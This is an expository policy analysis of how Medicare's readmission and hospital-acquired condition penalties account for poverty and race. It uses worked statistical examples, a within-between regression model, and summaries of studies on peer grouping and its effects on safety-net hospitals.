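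Post-processing looks vulnerable to such a challenge. It changes each person's payment according to their race, as Reitsma and colleagues explain in a policy brief, *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025). It also depends on recording everyone's race correctly, but Medicare's race data are partly inferred and often contain errors.

Constrained regression sets the same payment for a white patient and a Black patient with identical records, which should make it easier to defend. But the government would still have chosen the weights to benefit particular racial groups, and courts can strike down a rule that never mentions race if its purpose is discriminatory. It is uncertain how they would treat such a formula.

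Massachusetts uses a more cautious approach in its Medicaid program. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* states the principle that payments should cover the cost of meeting each person's needs rather than match past spending, which may have been unfair. The state has used social factors in its payment formulas since 2016. *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients in Medicaid Managed Care* examines the state's newer primary care formula, which does not use race to set payments, and compares payments across racial groups to check that the formula does not underpay for minority patients.

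## Can the data tell a provider's failings from its patients' circumstances?

The readmissions example assumed that three of the five extra points came from hardship and two from worse care, but Medicare doesn't know the real split. People who would leave poverty out of the formula suspect that worse care explains much of the gap, while people who would adjust for poverty suspect hardship. If hospital records could show the real split, the two sides would have much less to argue about.

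*Ad Hoc SDS Responses for NQF #0505* (Long, Dorsey and Bernheim, 2016), written for the Yale center that develops Medicare's readmission measures, describes four ways poverty can lead to readmission. Poor patients may arrive in worse health, go to worse hospitals, receive worse care than other patients in the same hospital, or face hardship at home.

Statisticians have a good method for separating the effect of worse hospitals from the effect of poverty. It is much harder to tell whether poor patients do worse than others in the same hospital because they receive worse care or because of hardship at home.

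### Two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B treat equal numbers of patients, but B has many more poor ones:

| Hospital | Share of patients who are poor | Better-off patients who return | Poor patients who return | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 17% | 15.2% |
| B | 60% | 18% | 20% | 19.2% |

At either hospital, poor patients are two points more likely to return than better-off patients. Both groups are three points more likely to return from B than from A. We assume for now that the two points come from hardship and the three from worse care at B. The hospitals' overall rates differ by 4.0 points, of which 3.0 reflect the true difference in quality. The other point arises because a larger share of B's patients are poor (0.5 × 2 = 1.0).

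The simplest way to adjust is a *pooled regression*, which compares all poor patients with all better-off ones, regardless of which hospital treated them. With 100 patients at each hospital, 19.57% of the 70 poor patients return, compared with 15.92% of the 130 better-off patients. Poverty therefore seems to add 3.65 percentage points of risk instead of two.

The extra 1.65 points come from B's bad care. B treated 60 of the 70 poor patients but only 40 of the 130 better-off ones, and the regression doesn't account for which hospital treated each patient, so it attributes the harm to poverty. B then gets an allowance of 0.5 × 3.65 = 1.8 points relative to A, which is too generous.

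The remedy is to give each hospital its own baseline, called a *fixed effect*, in the regression. The estimate for poverty then comes only from comparing poor patients with others at the same hospital. The difference between them is two points at both A and B, so B's allowance is 1.0 point and the adjusted gap is 3.0 points.

Peer grouping compares each hospital only with similar ones, so if A and B are both typical of their kind, the gap disappears.

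| Method | Allowance for B relative to A | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | None | 4.0 points |
| Within-hospital adjustment | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| Pooled adjustment | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Comparison only with similar hospitals | 4.0 points | None |

### The within-between model

One equation covers all of these methods:

yᵢⱼ = α + β_W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + β_B x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

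Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i of hospital j returns and 0 otherwise. xᵢⱼ is 1 if the patient is poor and 0 otherwise, and x̄ⱼ is the share of the hospital's patients who are poor. The *within-hospital effect*, β_W, is the difference in return rates between poor and better-off patients of the same hospital. The *between-hospital effect*, β_B, is how much hospitals' overall return rates differ with their share of poor patients. uⱼ is whatever distinguishes hospital j from others with the same share, and eᵢⱼ is chance. Lloren and colleagues used a log-odds version of this equation to measure the gap inside each hospital.

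In the example, β_W is 2 points. β_B is 8 points, because the overall rate rises by 4.0 points when the share of poor patients rises by 0.5. Subtracting β_W from β_B leaves 6 points, which is how much any patient's risk would rise if they moved from a hospital with no poor patients to one with only poor patients. B's share is 0.5 higher than A's, so the same patient's risk would be 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 points higher at B than at A.

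A pooled regression mixes the two effects:

pooled effect = (1 − w)β_W + wβ_B

The weight w is the share of the variation in poverty that lies between hospitals. Overall, 35% of patients are poor, so the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Each hospital's share differs from that average by 0.25, so the variance between hospitals is 0.25² = 0.0625. Therefore w = 0.0625/0.2275 = 0.275, and the pooled effect is 0.725 × 2 + 0.275 × 8 = 3.65. If A and B had the same share of poor patients, w would be zero and pooling would do no harm.

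After estimating the equation, the designer still has to decide what to excuse. If the expected rate allows only for β_W, each hospital is held responsible for (β_B − β_W)x̄ⱼ + uⱼ, which includes the three points at B. If the expected rate also allows for the rest of β_B, each hospital is held responsible only for uⱼ, much as under peer grouping.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the within-provider method to physician groups. They first estimated the effects of patients' characteristics, with a fixed effect for every group, and used these estimates to give each patient a risk score that left out the group's influence. They then compared each group's actual results with its patients' risk scores, using a model that pulls small groups' estimated results toward the average. Separating the groups' influence from that of their patients' characteristics was sensible, because the quarter of groups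 with the worst results typically drew patients from areas with a poverty rate of 13.7%, compared with 11.0% for the best quarter.

Medicare already adjusts for age and illness this way. Hoyer, Padula and colleagues, in *Patterns of Hospital Performance on the Hospital-Wide 30-Day Readmission Metric*, explain that Medicare estimates the effects of these characteristics from differences within hospitals and then removes them from comparisons between hospitals. Medicare could therefore adjust for poverty by adding a variable and applying the same statistical principle.

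The method needs hospitals that treat both poor patients and others. A hospital with only poor patients contributes nothing to the estimate of β_W, because it has no other patients to compare them with. Its allowance has to be based on the gap between the two groups at other hospitals, where the poor patients may be less poor.

### Results from Medicare's records

Researchers tested within-hospital adjustment on Medicare's records of 1,169,014 admissions to 2,215 hospitals in 2013 and 2014. They added clinical and social characteristics that the penalty formula leaves out, and estimated the effects of these characteristics only by comparing patients of the same hospital.

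The additions reduced the overall variation in hospitals' readmission rates by 9.6%. Under Medicare's own formula, the fifth of hospitals with the most high-risk patients had a readmission rate about one percentage point higher than the fifth with the fewest. The additions cut this difference by 0.53 points, or 54%. They would also have reduced penalties by 41% for the tenth of hospitals whose penalties fell most. The additions more than halved the difference between the two groups but had a much smaller effect on overall variation because most of the variation between hospitals has little to do with how many high-risk patients they treat.

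High-risk patients' use of worse hospitals doesn't explain the 54%, because the method keeps that effect in the score. Some of the 54% could still come from hospitals treating these patients worse than their other patients. Clinical characteristics also contributed, so poverty doesn't account for all of it. The other 46% could come from worse care or from patient characteristics that the records don't show.

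Surveys contain much more about patients than Medicare's records. Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams (2015), in *Patient Characteristics and Differences in Hospital Readmission Rates*, linked Medicare records to a national survey of older Americans that covers savings, education, memory, depression, friends and family, and whether people can walk a block or get out of a chair. They tested 29 characteristics beyond Medicare's usual adjustments. Twenty-two of them helped predict readmission, and 17 differed between patients at the hospitals with the highest and lowest readmission rates. On 16 of those 17, patients at the high-rate hospitals were the ones at greater risk.

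With the usual adjustments, patients at the fifth of hospitals with the highest readmission rates were 4.41 percentage points more likely to be readmitted than patients at the fifth with the lowest. Adding the survey's information reduced this gap by 48%, to 2.29 points. Barnett and colleagues also tried to avoid blaming patients for bad hospitals, but their sample of 8,067 admissions from nearly 1,900 hospitals had too few per hospital to compare patients within each one. They compared patients within each fifth instead. If poorer patients use the worse hospitals inside each fifth, the adjustment still attributes some of the hospitals' failings to patients.

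It is also uncertain how much of this is due to poverty and how much to illness. Advisory Board's *The link between socioeconomic status and readmissions* (2022) summarizes research in which community and social factors had only a modest effect on readmission rates. Cher and colleagues studied surgical patients and concluded that dual eligibility reflects unmeasured illness rather than social risk, according to Physician's Weekly. If that is true more widely, better medical records could replace much of the adjustment for poverty.

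The planning office of the US health department (ASPE) studied the penalties in a 2016 report to Congress, *Social Risk Factors and Performance Under Medicare’s Value-Based Payment Programs*. It found that dual-eligible patients had higher odds of readmission than other patients of the same hospital, and that the odds also depended on the hospital. The report gives three possible reasons why safety-net hospitals do worse: their patients may differ in unmeasured ways, their care may be worse, or the hospitals may lack money and support in the community. Fixed effects don't distinguish between these explanations, because a hospital's baseline includes everything its patients have in common.

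### The same patients at different hospitals

Another team dealt with unmeasured differences between patients by following people who had stayed at two hospitals. They randomly split Medicare admissions from July 2014 to June 2015 into halves. They used one half to calculate each hospital's readmission rate by Medicare's method and sorted the hospitals into quarters by that rate. In the other half, they looked for people with two stays for similar diagnoses, more than a month but less than a year apart, at hospitals in different quarters. Because of the split, the same readmission couldn't both lower a hospital's rank and count as evidence that the rank was right.

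The researchers found 9,355 people who had stayed at one hospital in the best quarter and one in the worst. Within 30 days, 23.1% were readmitted after their stay at the better hospital and 25.1% after their stay at the worse one. The difference was 1.95 percentage points, or about one extra readmission for every 50 patients. About half had used the better hospital first, so the order of the stays doesn't explain the difference.

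Medicare's adjusted readmission rates averaged 15.0% in the best quarter of hospitals and 16.3% in the worst, so the worst quarter's rate was about 9% higher. Among people who used hospitals in both quarters, it was about 8% higher. Since these were the same people, most of their circumstances were the same too, and the result is good evidence that Medicare's rates reflect real differences between hospitals. Taken at face value, it leaves little of the gap to be explained by unmeasured differences between patients.

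This seems to contradict Barnett and colleagues, who traced 48% of the difference between hospitals to their patients, but both estimates are imprecise. The true difference for people who used two hospitals could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.5 points, and the patients' share in Barnett and colleagues' study could be anywhere from 15% to 76%. Both results are consistent with patients accounting for a third of the difference and hospitals for the rest.

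People who use two hospitals within a year are sicker than most patients, and whatever made them change hospitals may have affected their recovery. Someone who falls ill while staying with a relative, for example, may go to an unfamiliar hospital and also have more help at home afterward.

The study shows that hospitals differ, but it doesn't show that poor patients use the worse ones. Safety-net hospitals made up 26% of the worst quarter and 20% of the best, but about a third of each of the two middle quarters. Hoyer and colleagues, who used a different definition of a safety-net hospital and slightly earlier data, found a clearer pattern, with 37% of safety-net hospitals in the worst quarter, compared with 22% of other hospitals.

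However, Hoyer and colleagues also found that 31 of the 49 academic medical centers with a leading cancer center were in the worst quarter. It is hard to believe that most of these hospitals give some of the worst care in the country. They probably take complicated patients whose risks the formula underestimates, and the formula may also underestimate the risks of safety-net hospitals' patients. Hoyer and colleagues leave open whether worse scores reflect worse care, poor adjustment or both.

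### Worse care inside a hospital

The two-hospital example gave the right answer because it assumed that the gap inside each hospital came from hardship and the gap between the hospitals came from care. Other causes could produce exactly the same readmission rates:

| Cause of the two-point gap inside each hospital | Cause of the three-point gap between A and B | True difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
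| Hardship | Care | 3.0 points |
| Half hardship, half care | Care | 3.5 points |
| Care | Care | 4.0 points |
| Hardship | One point from B's neighborhood, two from care | 2.0 points |

If both hospitals neglect their poor patients, B does more harm than A because it has more of them. When neglect explains the whole two-point gap, the unadjusted difference of 4.0 is correct, and within-hospital adjustment excuses B for one point of bad care. In the last row, the method has the opposite problem, because it counts patients' circumstances against the hospital. For example, if B's neighborhood has no pharmacy, even its better-off patients may struggle to get their medicine.

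The allowance is an average over all hospitals, so the method excuses a hospital for treating its poor patients worse only to the extent that hospitals do so on average. If poor patients at a third hospital were five percentage points more likely to return than its better-off patients, the formula would excuse about two of those points and count the other three against the hospital.

If the gap came only from hardship that hospitals can't influence, it should be about the same at hospitals whose patients live in similar conditions. Lloren and colleagues found that the gap for pneumonia ranged from about −1 to 3.6 points across hospitals and tended to be larger at those with worse overall readmission rates (correlation 0.44). That suggests care contributes to the gap, although patients' living conditions also vary between hospitals. For heart attacks, there was almost no such correlation.

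A gap that is the same everywhere is harder to interpret. ASPE found that the effect of dual eligibility was fairly similar across hospitals. Hardship that affects poor patients wherever they are treated would produce this pattern, but so would a habit that all hospitals share, such as spending less time on patients who ask fewer questions.

Long and colleagues oppose adding poverty or race to the readmission formula, partly because of evidence of bias in the care of poor and Black patients. They also say that much of poverty's effect on readmission comes from the hospitals where poor patients go. This second point is a strong objection to pooled adjustment, but not to within-hospital adjustment, which leaves the effect of worse hospitals in the score. Only their evidence of unequal care inside hospitals is an objection to within-hospital adjustment.

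### What further data could show

Following patients between hospitals doesn't reveal whether a hospital neglects its poor patients, because those patients are poor wherever they are treated. Researchers could check whether poor patients benefit as much as others from using a better hospital, but they would need a larger sample. About 2,200 of the 9,355 people in the comparison of best and worst hospitals came from poor areas. With so few, the margin of error would be roughly three points either way, larger than the difference the researchers were trying to measure.

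Records of the care itself would help more. Suppose 90% of better-off patients but 70% of poor patients leave both A and B with a follow-up appointment, and an appointment lowers the risk of readmission by five points. The difference in appointment rates then accounts for 0.2 × 5 = 1 point of the two-point gap, and the true difference between the hospitals is 3.5 points, as in the second row of the table above.

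That calculation requires knowing how much an appointment helps. Hospitals may make appointments mainly for patients who seem likely to keep them, and those patients might have done well anyway. A trial that offers appointments at random would provide the best evidence.

It would also help to know which doctor or ward treated each patient. The National Academies committee pointed out that when Medicare scores whole hospitals, differences between doctors at one hospital count as differences within a provider. If B assigns its poor patients to less experienced doctors, a comparison within the hospital counts the resulting gap as an effect of poverty. Comparing patients of the same doctor would show how much of the gap comes from such assignments, but not whether a doctor treats poor patients worse than other patients.

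We could test the hardship explanation with better information about patients' lives. In Barnett and colleagues' survey data, 18.4% of patients in the poorest quarter by assets returned, compared with 12.1% in the richest quarter. Patients with friends nearby also returned less often. If the gap inside hospitals nearly vanished among patients with similar savings, health and help at home, neglect would be a less likely explanation, though still possible, because staff may also give less attention to people who are depressed or alone.

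Even with complete records, people would still disagree about what counts as equal care. If a nurse gives every patient the same printed instructions, the records will show no difference in treatment, although the instructions are useless to a patient who can't read them. Long and colleagues count this as worse care, but a hospital with no money for extra staff might attribute the problem to the patient's circumstances.

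Until someone collects such data, Medicare must decide what to assume. Long and colleagues would adjust for poverty only with clear evidence that the extra risk is unrelated to the quality of care, while Nerenz and colleagues would adjust by default. This choice matters less if Medicare adjusts only for differences between patients in the same hospital. In the two-hospital example, that method can wrongly excuse B for at most one point, while comparing B only with similar hospitals can wrongly excuse it for all four.

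## What happened to hospitals before and after poverty entered the penalty formula

From the start of the readmission penalties in fiscal year 2013 through fiscal year 2018, Medicare compared every hospital with the national average and ignored poverty. Since fiscal year 2019 it has used peer grouping, which compares each hospital only with others that have a similar share of patients eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid. The switch should help settle whether a strict standard pushes hospitals that serve poor patients to improve or takes away money they need for care.

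Researchers have studied what happened to patients in the first period closely. For the second period, they have mostly studied who pays.

### Results under the unadjusted formula

*Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions without Hurting Patient Outcomes* (Yang, Huckfeldt and colleagues, 2022) sorted the 3,388 hospitals subject to the program in fiscal year 2013 into fifths by their share of dual-eligible stays, as Medicare does now. Dual-eligible patients accounted for an average of 47.0% of Medicare stays in the top fifth and 9.8% in the bottom fifth. The average profit margin was zero in the top fifth and 10.8% in the bottom fifth.

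The researchers used records of 6.8 million hospital stays by people aged 65 and over to compare the years before Congress passed the law (January 2007 to March 2010) with the first two years of penalties (October 2012 to November 2014). For each fifth, they estimated how far patients' results departed from that fifth's earlier trend. They then subtracted the change in the bottom fifth from the change in the top fifth. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, cancels out anything that affected both fifths equally.

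| Change in percentage points | Top fifth (most dual-eligible patients) | Bottom fifth (fewest) | Top minus bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days, heart attack | −3.3 | −0.7* | −2.5* |
| Readmitted within 30 days, heart failure | −3.5 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Readmitted within 30 days, pneumonia | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0.1* |
| Died within 30 days of discharge, heart attack | 0.6* | 0.1* | 0.5* |
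| Died within 30 days of discharge, heart failure | 1.4 | 0.0* | 1.3 |
| Died within 30 days of discharge, pneumonia | 0.6* | 0.1* | 0.5* |
| Living at home on the 90th day, heart attack | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2* |
| Living at home on the 90th day, heart failure | 3.9 | 4.4 | −0.5* |
| Living at home on the 90th day, pneumonia | 0.8* | 0.5* | 0.4* |

An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant. Some differences look slightly off because of rounding. "Living at home" means alive, not in a hospital or care facility, and not receiving home health services.

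Readmissions at these hospitals fell for all three conditions. If the penalties had pushed the hospitals into a downward spiral, readmissions should have fallen less there than elsewhere. Before the law, 26.4% of heart failure patients at the top fifth of hospitals were readmitted, compared with 21.7% at the bottom fifth, and that gap then shrank by 1.9 percentage points. The heart attack gap may have shrunk too, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. For pneumonia, the two groups improved about equally.

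The deaths after heart failure are a serious warning. For every 1,000 patients, the top fifth had 19 fewer readmissions and 13 more deaths than it would have had if it had changed only as much as the bottom fifth. A penalty that reduced readmissions but caused that many more deaths would be hard to defend.

It isn't clear that the penalty caused the deaths. Yang and colleagues cite research that found almost identical changes in deaths after heart failure at penalized and unpenalized hospitals, and other research that found these deaths were already rising before the program. Another Medicare rule may have moved milder cases to outpatient care, so the patients still admitted to hospitals were sicker. But that shift could explain the table only if it was larger at hospitals with many poor patients.

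The estimate also assumes that each fifth's earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. If the true trends diverged by an extra quarter of a point a year, the error over five years would be about as large as the difference in deaths. The same caution applies to the readmissions. Because the program was national, there were no similar hospitals outside it to show what would have happened without it.

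### Other reasons a readmission rate can fall

A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so more deaths can make a hospital's readmission rate look better. If the extra heart failure patients who died would have had the usual 26% chance of readmission, their deaths lowered the rate by about 0.3 points (1.3 × 0.26). If all of them would have been readmitted, their deaths lowered it by 1.3 points. So deaths could account for only part of the 1.9-point difference.

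Hospitals can also treat returning patients without formally admitting them. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* explains that Medicare's definition counts only inpatient stays, so a patient who spends a night under observation doesn't count as a readmission. Economic research on the program found that readmissions fell by 5% and deaths within 30 days by 3%. Better care explained 55% to 60% of the fall in readmissions. Much of the rest seems to have come from hospitals admitting fewer returning patients. They did this only when a readmission could lead to a penalty, and it appeared to harm the patients they turned away.

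Hospitals can also improve their scores by recording more illnesses for each patient, which raises the readmission rate expected under Medicare's formula. If fuller records raise the expected rate from 16% to 17%, the ratio for a hospital that readmits 20% of its patients falls from 1.25 to 1.18, even though the same patients return. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using no more than nine recorded illnesses per patient.

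Another possible explanation is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a hospital's true readmission rate is 20% and it treats 100 heart failure patients. Chance will often move its measured rate by four points in either direction. If Medicare penalizes the hospital after a rate of 24%, the next rate will probably be lower even if the hospital does nothing. This is a serious problem for studies that compare penalized hospitals with others. It matters less for Yang and colleagues, who grouped hospitals by their patients' poverty rather than by past readmission rates.

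Some economists tested the penalties with a *regression-kink design* and concluded that the program had little effect on readmissions. The original penalty started at a ratio of 1, so a graph of the penalty against the ratio bends at that point. If fines change what hospitals do, a graph of later readmissions against the ratio should bend there too. The economists also argued that the methods in most earlier studies often can't identify the program's effect. Their own method would miss an effect that reached all hospitals alike, such as one from publicity about readmissions or fear of future fines.

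Fairly good evidence suggests that hospitals with many poor patients kept up with other hospitals while Medicare's penalty formula ignored poverty, at least for the first two years. The evidence that the penalties made them improve is much weaker.

### Why the gap in penalties closed

Banerjee, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2022), in *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals*, found less catching up than Yang and colleagues did. They used Medicare's published adjusted readmission rates to compare safety-net hospitals, defined as the quarter of hospitals with the most patients on income-based benefits, with the rest. Between the rates published in 2009–2010 and those published in 2014–2016, heart failure readmissions fell from 25.3% to 22.9% at safety-net hospitals and from 24.3% to 22.1% elsewhere. After adjusting for other hospital characteristics, they found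 that safety-net hospitals improved by 0.23 percentage points more than the rest for pneumonia, which was statistically significant, but found no detectable difference in improvement for heart attack or heart failure.

Each hospital's published rate is pulled toward the national average, which shrinks both the gap and any change in it. Banerjee and colleagues also compared safety-net hospitals with all others, not only with those that had the fewest poor patients. Both choices would make their differences smaller than Yang and colleagues'. Neither study suggests that safety-net hospitals fell behind. Boston University's *Safety net hospitals cut readmissions but changes to penalty program urged* reports that an earlier study led by Kathleen Carey found significant progress at these hospitals but still recommended considering changes to the penalties.

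Average penalties moved closer together over the same years:

| Fiscal year | Average penalty, safety-net hospitals | Average penalty, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.37% | 0.28% |
| 2014 | 0.34% | 0.25% |
| 2015 | 0.49% | 0.52% |
| 2016 | 0.48% | 0.52% |

The differences in 2015 and 2016 were not statistically significant. The American Hospital Association reported a similar finding from a 2017 study in *JAMA*. The researchers thought better results for heart failure and pneumonia might be the reason.

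The table suggests that the gap between safety-net and other hospitals closed because other hospitals' penalties rose faster. Safety-net hospitals' average penalty also rose between 2013 and 2016. The maximum penalty increased from 1% to 3% during this time, so the earlier and later figures are on different scales. Safety-net hospitals were still more likely to be penalized. Banerjee and colleagues found that 72% of them paid a penalty in all four years, compared with 59% of other hospitals.

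These figures weaken the argument that the unadjusted formula was depriving hospitals for the poor of money they needed, since by 2015 their average penalty was no larger than other hospitals'. But the same percentage penalty can do more damage to a hospital with no profit margin than to one with a margin of 10.8%.

### Black and white patients in the same hospitals

A hospital can lower its overall readmission rate while some of its patients do worse. Chaiyachati, Qi and Werner (2018) looked for this in records of 58.2 million discharges from 3,871 hospitals between 2007 and 2015, in *Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates*. They compared Black and white patients of the same hospital, adjusting for age, sex, illness and dual eligibility. They defined a safety-net hospital as one in the top quarter of its state for its share of Medicaid patients.

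| Date | Black patients readmitted, safety-net hospitals | White patients readmitted, safety-net hospitals | Gap, safety-net hospitals | Gap, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 | 18.39% | 17.34% | 1.05 points | 1.04 points |
| Spring 2010, after the law passed | 18.32% | 17.08% | 1.24 points | 1.16 points |
| Fall 2012, when penalties began | 15.91% | 15.72% | 0.19 points | 0.70 points |
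| Summer 2015 | 16.30% | 15.64% | 0.66 points | 0.77 points |

At safety-net hospitals, the gap almost vanished between the passage of the law and the first penalties, then partly reopened. It reopened only for illnesses that the program did not target, which made up more than 85% of all discharges. For heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the gap narrowed before the penalties and then stayed about the same.

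Chaiyachati and colleagues had suspected that hospitals short of money would move staff and services toward the illnesses they could be fined for and away from other patients. Their results fit that suspicion but don't establish it. The gap widened by 0.04 points per quarter after 2012, which wasn't significantly faster than before 2010. The biggest change in the period was the narrowing, which happened before any hospital had paid a fine.

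If hospitals did shift their efforts in this way, the narrow list of conditions contributed at least as much as the missing adjustment for poverty. Even when the adjustment reduces its fine, a hospital that serves poor patients still gains more from preventing readmissions after heart failure than after a stroke, because stroke is not on the list.

### A penalty that still doesn't adjust

Another Medicare program, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, has never adjusted its scores for poverty. Since fiscal year 2015, it has ranked hospitals on infections and other harm that patients suffer during their stay, and taken 1% of Medicare payments from the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. A separate program also ties money to infection rates.

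Hsu, Wang and colleagues followed four kinds of infection at 618 hospitals from 2013 to mid-2018 in *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* (2020). They found no improvement linked to either program, at safety-net hospitals or elsewhere. Safety-net hospitals had 23% more bloodstream infections per day of central-line use than other hospitals in 2013, and 15% more in the last year of the study. For urinary infections from catheters, the gap went from 38% to 24%. Neither change was statistically significant.

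Medicare also kept penalizing safety-net hospitals more often than others for hospital-acquired conditions. It revised the scoring in 2018 and 2019 but did not adjust it for poverty. In fiscal year 2020 it penalized 33% of safety-net hospitals and 22% of others, according to figures in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024). Part of that difference reflects other features of the hospitals, such as teaching. Over half of those with the most intensive teaching programs were penalized, compared with about a fifth of nonteaching hospitals. After adjusting for such features, safety-net hospitals still had 41% higher odds of a penalty. CMS left the program unchanged in its rule for fiscal year 2027.

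Several years of penalties did not lower infection rates or close the gap, even though infections ought to be the best case for an unadjusted penalty. As the National Quality Forum's panel pointed out, a patient's poverty is unlikely to cause a catheter infection. Leaving poverty out of a score may keep the standard high without ensuring that hospitals meet it.

The penalty's sharp cutoff may be part of the problem, because a hospital well inside the worst quarter pays the same 1% even if it improves slightly.

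### How peer grouping works

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress required Medicare to account for poverty when setting readmission penalties. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty* (McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2019) describes how Medicare does this. Each year, Medicare sorts hospitals into five equal groups by their share of dual-eligible stays. In the first year, that share was up to 13.7% in the bottom group and started at about 31% in the top group.

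The readmission ratios still ignore poverty, but the penalty for each condition now starts at the group's median instead of at 1. In simplified form:

penalty = m × Σ [payment share × (ratio − group median)], up to a maximum of 3%

The sum covers only conditions for which the hospital had at least 25 eligible discharges and a ratio above the median. The payment share is the fraction of the hospital's base payments that comes from the condition. The multiplier m makes the change *budget neutral*, meaning that Medicare aims to collect the same total as under the old rule, so lower penalties for some hospitals require higher penalties for others. According to ICD10monitor's *Changes in Readmission Adjustment Factors*, however, the totals never quite match, because Medicare has to set the figures in advance from an estimate.

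Suppose heart failure brings in 10% of payments at each of two hospitals, neither has excess readmissions for anything else, and m is 1:

| Hospital | Ratio | Group median | Old penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many poor patients | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Few poor patients | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Both hospitals still save 0.1% of their payments for each 0.01 they cut from their ratio. Only hospitals in the poorer group with ratios between 1.00 and 1.04 lose this incentive to improve, while hospitals in the richer group with ratios between 0.98 and 1.00 gain it. Peer grouping lowers the standard for hospitals with many poor patients, but most of those still penalized have about the same financial incentive to improve as before.

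McCarthy and colleagues counted how many hospitals' penalty status changed under the new rule in fiscal year 2019, using four of the six conditions. Of 3,173 hospitals, 2,292 would be penalized under either rule, 217 only under the old rule, and 89 only under the new one. The share of hospitals penalized fell from 91.6% to 77.6% in the top group, but only from 75.9% to 74.4% in the other four groups. About three quarters of hospitals can be penalized even though the thresholds are medians, because exceeding the median for one condition is enough.

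The change was larger for heart failure alone. The number of top-group hospitals with a heart failure penalty fell by 115, or 18% of the group. If a more lenient standard weakens effort, the effect should show up at these hospitals.

### How much money moved

Researchers compared the penalties that 3,049 hospitals paid in fiscal year 2018, the last year of the old rule, with those they paid in 2019. Hospitals in the group with the most dual-eligible patients paid $22.4 million less in total, or roughly $37,000 less per hospital. Those in the group with the fewest paid $12.3 million more, or roughly $20,000 more per hospital. The largest saving for a single hospital was over $436,000, and the largest increase was $225,000.

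Peer grouping saved safety-net hospitals somewhat more than the $17 million that Joynt Maddox and colleagues estimated they would save if Medicare put social factors into the formula. This is expected, because peer grouping also excuses any bad care that similar hospitals share.

Later results were similar. *Three-Year Impact Of Stratification In The Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2022) found that the average penalty fell by 0.09 percentage points at hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients, 0.08 points at rural hospitals, and 0.06 points at hospitals with many Black and Hispanic patients. For a hospital with $40 million in base payments, 0.09 points is $36,000 a year. The article calls the change a modest step toward equity, which seems fair, since that sum won't save a failing hospital and a penalty smaller by that amount probably won't make a good hospital less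 careful.

ICD10monitor asks whether hospitals with many Medicaid patients should get this relief, since Medicare already pays them extra for treating a disproportionate share of poor patients. If the extra payment covers the cost of caring for poor patients well, then also holding these hospitals to a lower standard compensates them twice. But safety-net hospitals had higher readmission rates even while the payment was in place, so it may not have been enough.

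### Problems with the groups

Medicare's five groups are a crude way to measure poverty. Researchers examined 3,119 hospitals in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 and found that dual-eligible shares within the same group differed by as much as 69 percentage points. Within a group, each additional percentage point was associated with a readmission rate 0.01 points worse relative to the group's median. A hospital where 90% of patients are dual-eligible would thus look about half a point worse than one with 40%, although Medicare treats them as equals.

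A tiny change in the patients of a hospital near a boundary can move it into a group with a different standard. Between 2019 and 2020, 8.8% of hospitals changed groups. Those that moved to a group with fewer dual-eligible patients had penalties 0.096 points higher, on average, than hospitals that did not change groups. That difference is about as much as the top group gained from peer grouping. These shifts in penalties did not correspond to changes in the hospitals' readmission rates.

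States also differ in who qualifies for Medicaid, so hospitals in states with broader eligibility are more often placed in a group with more lenient penalty standards, even if their patients are no poorer.

A formula that adjusted smoothly for each hospital's share would remove the jumps at the boundaries, though not the differences between states.

*Social risk adjustment in the hospital readmissions reduction program* (Rogstad, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reviewed fourteen studies of ways to account for poverty. In seven, adding social factors to the formula narrowed the differences between safety-net and other hospitals. In three, peer grouping lowered safety-net hospitals' penalties, and in two, using both methods narrowed the differences further. Two more showed that Medicare can adjust for social factors without hiding differences in quality between hospitals. Rogstad and colleagues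 conclude that the evidence supports adjustment as a way to pay hospitals more fairly.

That conclusion is about payment. A formula that sets a higher expected readmission rate for safety-net hospitals will almost automatically reduce their penalties, so these results provide little evidence about whether patients are better or worse off.

### The missing evidence on patients since 2019

Searches of the medical literature turn up no study of whether peer grouping changed readmissions or deaths at hospitals with many poor patients. People who opposed adjustment mainly predicted that hospitals would try less hard once Medicare expected less of them. That prediction remains untested for the program that provoked the argument, as does the prediction that relief from penalties would help these hospitals improve.

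The timing makes the new rule's effects hard to study. Medicare based its fiscal 2019 penalties on patients discharged between July 2014 and June 2017, so most of the behavior it judged came before the rule. Less than three years later, the COVID-19 pandemic changed who went to the hospital and why.

The patients in traditional Medicare were changing as well. The share of beneficiaries in private Medicare Advantage plans grew from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025. These plans tend to attract people who are healthier in ways that medical records don't fully show. As these people leave, the patients who remain in traditional Medicare are sicker than their records suggest, and a hospital's readmission ratio can rise even if its care is as good as before.

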